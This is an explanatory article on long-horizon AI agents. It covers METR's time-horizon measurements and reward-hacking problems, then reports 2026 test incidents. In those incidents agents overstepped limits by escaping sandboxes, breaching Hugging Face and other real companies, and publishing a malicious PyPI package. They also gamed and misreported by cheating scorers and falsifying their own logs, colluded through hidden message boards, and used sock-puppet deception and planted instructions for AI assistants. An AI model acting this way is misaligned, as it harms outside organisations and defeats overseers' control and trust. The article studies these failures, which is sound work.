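# Long-horizon AI agents and the risk of unintended real-world actions

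## What is a long-horizon AI agent, and how is its horizon measured?

A long-horizon AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to do tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. A person states the goal, and the agent plans, acts, reads the results and continues by itself until it finishes or runs out of time or budget. Because nobody approves each step, the agent can take actions toward its goal that nobody asked for. In 2026 several agents did this, and some broke into the systems of real organisations.

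The usual measure of how much an agent can do unaided is its time horizon, developed by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, most often 50%. Time horizons have grown very fast, but they are easy to misread and have become hard to measure for the strongest models.

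### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and supplies the tools, instructions, memory and limits.

An agent might be asked to find out why a company's website loads slowly. The harness sends the model this instruction and a description of each tool. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as run a command that lists the slowest pages. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes more reasoning and another call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or the harness stops it at a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read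 and write). One continuous attempt, from the first instruction to the end, is called a run. The full sequence of reasoning, calls and results is the run's trajectory.

A model can read only so much text at once, and the trajectory of a long run exceeds that limit. Many harnesses handle this with context compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far, the harness drops the older text, and the run continues from the summary. An instruction given at the start is then lost unless the summary includes it. Some harnesses also let an agent start subagents, which run the same model or another one. Each subagent does part of the task with its own memory and reports back. It receives only the parts of the original instructions that the first agent passes on.

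The harness affects how well an agent performs, so a score measures the model and harness together. When METR moved its tests from its own software platform to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old platform. METR suspects that its prompts and other details of the setup caused the difference.

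Agents under test usually work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems. The degree of isolation varies. A sandbox for a programming task may have no network connection, or it may have an open one so that the agent can download software, which also gives the agent access to much of the internet.

### Scope, error and misuse

A sandbox determines what an agent can reach. The agent's scope is the set of systems, data and kinds of action that the person in charge meant it to use. An out-of-scope action is one outside that set that nobody told or permitted the agent to take.

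Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in one code repository. While working, the agent finds a password for the company's live customer database and uses it to alter a record so that the test passes, which is an out-of-scope action. If the agent instead deletes the wrong file in the repository, it has made a plain error, possibly a serious one, but within the area it was asked to work on. If the developer tells the agent to break into a competitor's server and it complies, that is misuse, because a person wanted the harm and ordered it.

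This definition applies regardless of what the agent intended. An agent that attacks a real server after mistaking it for part of an exercise has still acted out of scope. This makes the definition easier to apply, because an investigator can usually tell from a trajectory which machine an agent connected to, but it is much harder to tell why.

Scope is difficult to judge because people seldom write it down in full. The developer in the example probably never mentioned the customer database, but most people would still say it was out of scope, based on what a sensible colleague would have understood. It is not rare for sensible colleagues to disagree about what is in scope, and no definition removes those disagreements.

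### Clock time, number of actions and human time

People may call an agent's work "long" because the run lasted all night, because it contained two thousand tool calls, or because the task would have taken a person a week. Work that is long by one of these measures can be short by another.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. Agents write code quickly, but much of the gap comes from taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error, and they have to look up less. METR does not publish how long agents take, because the times vary greatly with the company serving the model and the exact setup.

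An agent with a twelve-hour horizon might take only a couple of hours to finish a task that would take a person twelve. It might also run for three days on small, unconnected jobs without doing anything METR would count as long. METR gives the example of a thousand maths problems that take an hour each. It treats them as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

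The time horizon therefore measures difficulty in human hours. It gives a fair idea of how large a job people can hand over to an agent, but not of how long the agent will run or how many actions it will take. Each action is another chance for the agent to act outside its scope.

### METR's method

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and expanded its set of tasks in January 2026 under the name Time Horizon 1.1. The expanded set has 228 self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, looking up a fact on the web takes a few minutes, and speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor takes about eight hours.

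METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had too few successes or no valid timings.

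These people are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

Next, the agent attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR then checks the results for reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether each flagged run cheated. Under METR's standard rule, a success achieved by cheating counts as a failure.

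Each task now has a human time, and the agent has a record of successes and failures on it. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of human time as the explanatory variable, so that the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty. Tasks that closely resemble one another get less weight. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, the curve is

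$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at even odds. The number α reflects how capable the agent is overall, and β how much its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates both separately for each agent. At the 50% horizon, *h*, the left side is zero, so log₂ *h* = α/β, and the formula becomes

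$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta \log_2\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the two horizons are three halvings apart. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first and 4 to 1 at the second, so the log-odds rise from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386. β is the rise per halving, which is a third of that, 0.462. Each halving of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.59, and each doubling divides them by the same amount. A 24-hour task is twice as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.63, a success rate of 39%.

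The two horizons are so far apart that the decline must be gentle. The same gentle slope means that tasks must be much shorter for an agent to be highly reliable. On this curve, an agent that completes half of all twelve-hour tasks would reach 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, only after nearly ten halvings of task length, at about 44 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result.

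A good part of what looks like chance in the 50% success rate is a difference between tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. METR put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under a simple version of the logistic model with independent runs.

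### Ord's half-life

The logistic curve describes the results without explaining why success should fall with length. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation that is about as simple as one could be. A task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every stretch of the task (a constant hazard, in the language of survival statistics), then success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

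$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the hazard is constant, the success rate halves with every additional 12 hours of task length, from 50% at 12 hours to 25% at 24 and 12.5% at 36. The 80% horizon can then be calculated from the 50% horizon. Since 2^−0.322 ≈ 0.8, it is 0.322 × 12 hours, or about 3.9 hours. The agent in the worked example has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, so it does not fit this pattern. It succeeds less often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and more often on long ones.

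Real agents depart from the constant-hazard model in the same direction. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, the next simplest model. The Weibull adds a parameter, *k*, which equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when the hazard falls as the task goes on. For every AI model Hamilton examined, *k* was significantly below 1, and for most it was close to 0.6. Newer AI models had lower hazards throughout, but *k* hardly changed. For the people in METR's data, *k* was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would be more likely to succeed on very long tasks and less likely to succeed on very short ones.

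For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the competing curves give these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Logistic, β = 0.462 | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 28% | 6% | 20% |
| 96 hours | 20% | 0.4% | 9% |

The choice of curve matters little near the horizon but a great deal far from it. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing any data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

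The falling hazard is inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, because METR's data record whether a run succeeded but not where it went wrong. It does not show that agents grow more careful as they work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard, even if the hazard on each task is constant, because the hard tasks account for the early failures and the remaining tasks are those the agent was likely to manage anyway. The near-unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian report suggest that such a mixture explains much of the fall. These models describe the hazard of failing the task. An agent can complete its task and still act outside its scope in the same run, and none of these curves estimates how often that happens.

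### How fast horizons are growing

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks left that long-run estimate about the same, at 196 days, but made recent progress look faster. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. These three doubling times correspond to yearly growth of roughly 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold, so a two-year forecast depends heavily on which one is used.

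Part of that acceleration comes from the change in the task set. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

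Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November 2026 by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that stretches all the human times alike moves every model up or down together and leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. An error confined to the hard tasks could change the slope, and so the doubling time. This could have happened if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, and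 ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between task difficulty and the log of human completion time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models regardless of how long they took people. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Over the rest of the range the relation is close to a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

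The newest figures come from a revised test that METR released on 20 November 2026 with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The test adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the earlier set. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons keep doubling about every 110 days. That doubling time is slightly shorter than the 131 days of Time Horizon 1.1.

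The same update includes work whose answers no program can check, and models did poorly on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies only to work with a checkable result.

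### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The basic problem was a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and enough that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. Once an agent solves most of those 31, very little constrains the upper end of the curve, and a handful of results can change the estimated horizon by many hours.

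The confidence intervals show the effect. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. She was convinced instead by the fact that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought it would be over 100 hours.

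By June the tests no longer gave an upper bound, even when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For this judgment it relied on the general trend, extra information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it saw in the runs, such as poor choices about which measure of success to pursue.

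Most of the human times on the long tasks are also estimates, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because an attempt can take several days of an expert's time, and the expert may still fail. Errors in the estimates make the measured horizon less accurate. If a task that METR lists at 20 hours really takes 10, an agent that solves it gets credit for a task twice as long.

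Then there are successes that turn out on review to be illegitimate. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model got at hidden material that contained the expected answer. Three ways of treating such runs produced three different horizons:

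- With cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40.
- With the cheating runs left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- With cheating as success, it is over 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting those runs as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

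Using a strategy that the task forbids is an out-of-scope action, though a small one inside a test. The cheating that makes a horizon hard to measure is therefore a mild form of the behaviour that people worry about in real-world use. A horizon is meant to measure capability, but for a model that cheats often, it also depends heavily on propensity, or what the model tends to do. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

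The November test's longer tasks presumably raise the 16-hour ceiling, but the estimate of a working week is not necessarily as reliable as the estimate of a few minutes for GPT-4. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had data that reached up to 30 hours, and they saw no prior reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to keep the same shape on longer tasks.

### Horizons on real work

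METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and don't require negotiating with colleagues. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

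The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published in November 2026 about work inside the companies. He compares the 80% horizons in those figures with the ones METR's chart would imply for the same models. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no METR measurements for the comparison and converted scores from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. METR's own caveats would lead one to expect a large gap, which is a stronger objection to reading the chart as a forecast about jobs than to the chart itself. Anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone with a company's systems can more safely use the shorter horizon to judge whether its work will be correct.

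Cotra doubts that time horizons remain meaningful for tasks that take several weeks of human work. Nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project does divide into parts, and a project of several years nearly always should. Very few year-long tasks are indivisible in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents dividing up the work, others doing it, and all of them keeping thorough records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but she thinks it could go surprisingly far in software. A colleague of hers at METR has suggested measuring such large projects by the calendar time that a large team of people would need.

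## What have agents done to real systems during cybersecurity tests?

In July 2026, an OpenAI cybersecurity test became an unplanned trial of Cotra's idea of agents dividing up a large project and keeping records for one another. Tens of thousands of agents were working on the test, each supposedly alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and organized themselves to cheat, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google later disclosed that agents had attacked or tried to attack outside organizations during similar tests.

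Developers run these tests to learn how much damage a criminal could do with a model. The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. To measure a model's full ability, testers commonly switch off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the released product. In the best-documented cases, the agents had instructions to hack something and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent has, but nobody had given them permission to hack the organisations they ended up in.

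### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness and tells it to obtain the flag using only that weakness. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and believed the sandboxes had no route to the internet or to other agents. The agents could reach one shared service, a server called Artifactory inside OpenAI's network, to install software packages.

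ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken by the intended route. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents' use of the package server for other purposes had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models. In its longer technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

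| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training needed files it could not reach. It tried to get online through the package server and failed. | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server, starting with a request for a missing file. | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet through the server. | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
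| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. | No response reported |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal research network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. |

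OpenAI blocked the route to administrator access that it had found and rebuilt the server, which also erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. An internal team had seen the agents' message board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI acknowledges that when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents, who could have kept the tests closed, did not yet know about the board or grasp why it mattered. The company now accepts that some of these early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

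On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the server, and they soon had a new message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. This was enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring would also include a check of each run's record, which would fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on that check, but these agents spent the next several days trying to fool it.

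The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected to find material there from other attempts at such tests. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted 14 of them to the message board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get internal files, including more credentials, from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling a small part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

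In total, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which handle requests from its users. They downloaded four private code repositories, took some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to it, which never reached the live product. Agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a stranger's account at another, unnamed service to store what they had taken. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

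Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, in response to different activity. Agents, some of them running on another unreleased model, had turned back to OpenAI's network and were taking administrator control of a research cluster. While investigating that, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the details matched. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

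The company already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. The figures of 1,200 and 700 come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had made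 its time horizon so hard to estimate.

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. About ten hours later, it handed over its notes to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Their projects included swapping the target program for an easier one, altering the records of their own runs, and interfering with the grading. Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to beat the scorer.

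Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined it. The share among all 1,200 agents was lower, about 58%, presumably because some had stopped running by then. METR concludes from the agents' reasoning that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful for cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents.

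OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. Given METR's 90% figure, these must have been a small minority. In another case, an agent paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it.

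OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR's account fits the timing better, because the agents had the correct flags days before they broke into Hugging Face.

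METR also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified entries in the records of their own actions. The cases it found were all small trials, and where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than a human reader. METR admits that it could have missed subtler falsification, which matters because those records are the investigation's main evidence.

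OpenAI also limited what the investigation covered. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. They did not examine the message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network, how OpenAI responded, or how far the agents got into Hugging Face. The figure of 41 servers and the account of the missed warnings therefore come from OpenAI. The researchers were also not asked whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

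The researchers had generous access by industry standards, but it was still narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers estimate that this set covers a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly, and they could not run the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions.

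Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the researchers used agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. They made mistakes that took the researchers some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described the change that an agent had proposed to a Hugging Face repository under a misleading label, without making clear that the change was malicious. METR saw no sign that the reading agents were lying but is not confident it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages depend little on the reading agents' judgment, and the researchers checked them by tracing a random sample of messages back to the runs that produced them. The findings about what the agents were thinking when they joined are less certain.

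### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. By the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as serious. It published a reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September.

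An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag. In each of the seven runs, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

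Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same company. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that happened to belong to a real website. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online. In every run it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it continued, assuming that any system with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must be part of it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

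Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, found instructions in the fictional company's files telling staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to create a malicious package with that name and publish it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the company would install it. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number, including by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found an email service that did not require one.

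The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database, although it had no prior information that the company existed.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise too.

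The third model, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, was the only one of the three to stop after recognizing that its target was real. It could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. Later it noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

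In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has not studied this incident in the same depth, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the others.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

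### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to mistakes in setting up and running the tests than to faults in the models. It argued that the models attacked real systems because they had been given false information about where they were and thought the systems were simulated. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

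By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only basis was what Claude had written. On a closer reading, Mythos 5 had several times responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the rest of the run were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. When Anthropic restarted the run from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

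Anthropic now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been reckless about possible harm. The research model had stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran parts of the attack, the model usually kept going, so the original stop may have been luck.

The first account was partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, and it found no agent that pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise or hid what it had done. But the configuration error explains only how the agents could reach real companies, not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that it had reached one.

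Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, on much broader terms than those at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, is a separate, less extensive METR review that relied solely on the company's own report. For now, the harsher September account remains Anthropic's judgment of its own models, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that part.

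### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents internet access. They needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the test.

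In this case, the instructions listed the networks the agents were to attack and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, one of whose models took part. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet. Before then, it was not clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are harder to compare because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* says this is probably what happened in Sol's run.

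Most of the actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this effort. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a code change containing malware. To get the change accepted, it wrote to the maintainers under invented names and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants to follow.

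When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity. Anthropic had found no concealment of this kind in its own four incidents, one of which involved the same model. Its September assessment did not cover the AISI case, which the company plans to analyse separately.

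A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, though the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where the person who raised the alarm had run the code. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and because of human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. According to Risky Bulletin, the technical report also records points at which Mythos 5 held back from going further.

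AISI's security team discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general network monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They responded much faster than OpenAI did, but the agents had already been active for up to three days, and nobody had been watching the test as it ran.

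It is still unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI describes its own evidence as mixed. The agent invented a second reviewer, which shows that it was thinking about how people would react, but it might have done the same to fool simulated people. AISI also found that faulty instructions in some runs had led agents to think there was no legitimate solution. This can't fully explain the behavior, because agents acted the same way in runs where they had what they needed. AISI intends to have METR review this case as well.

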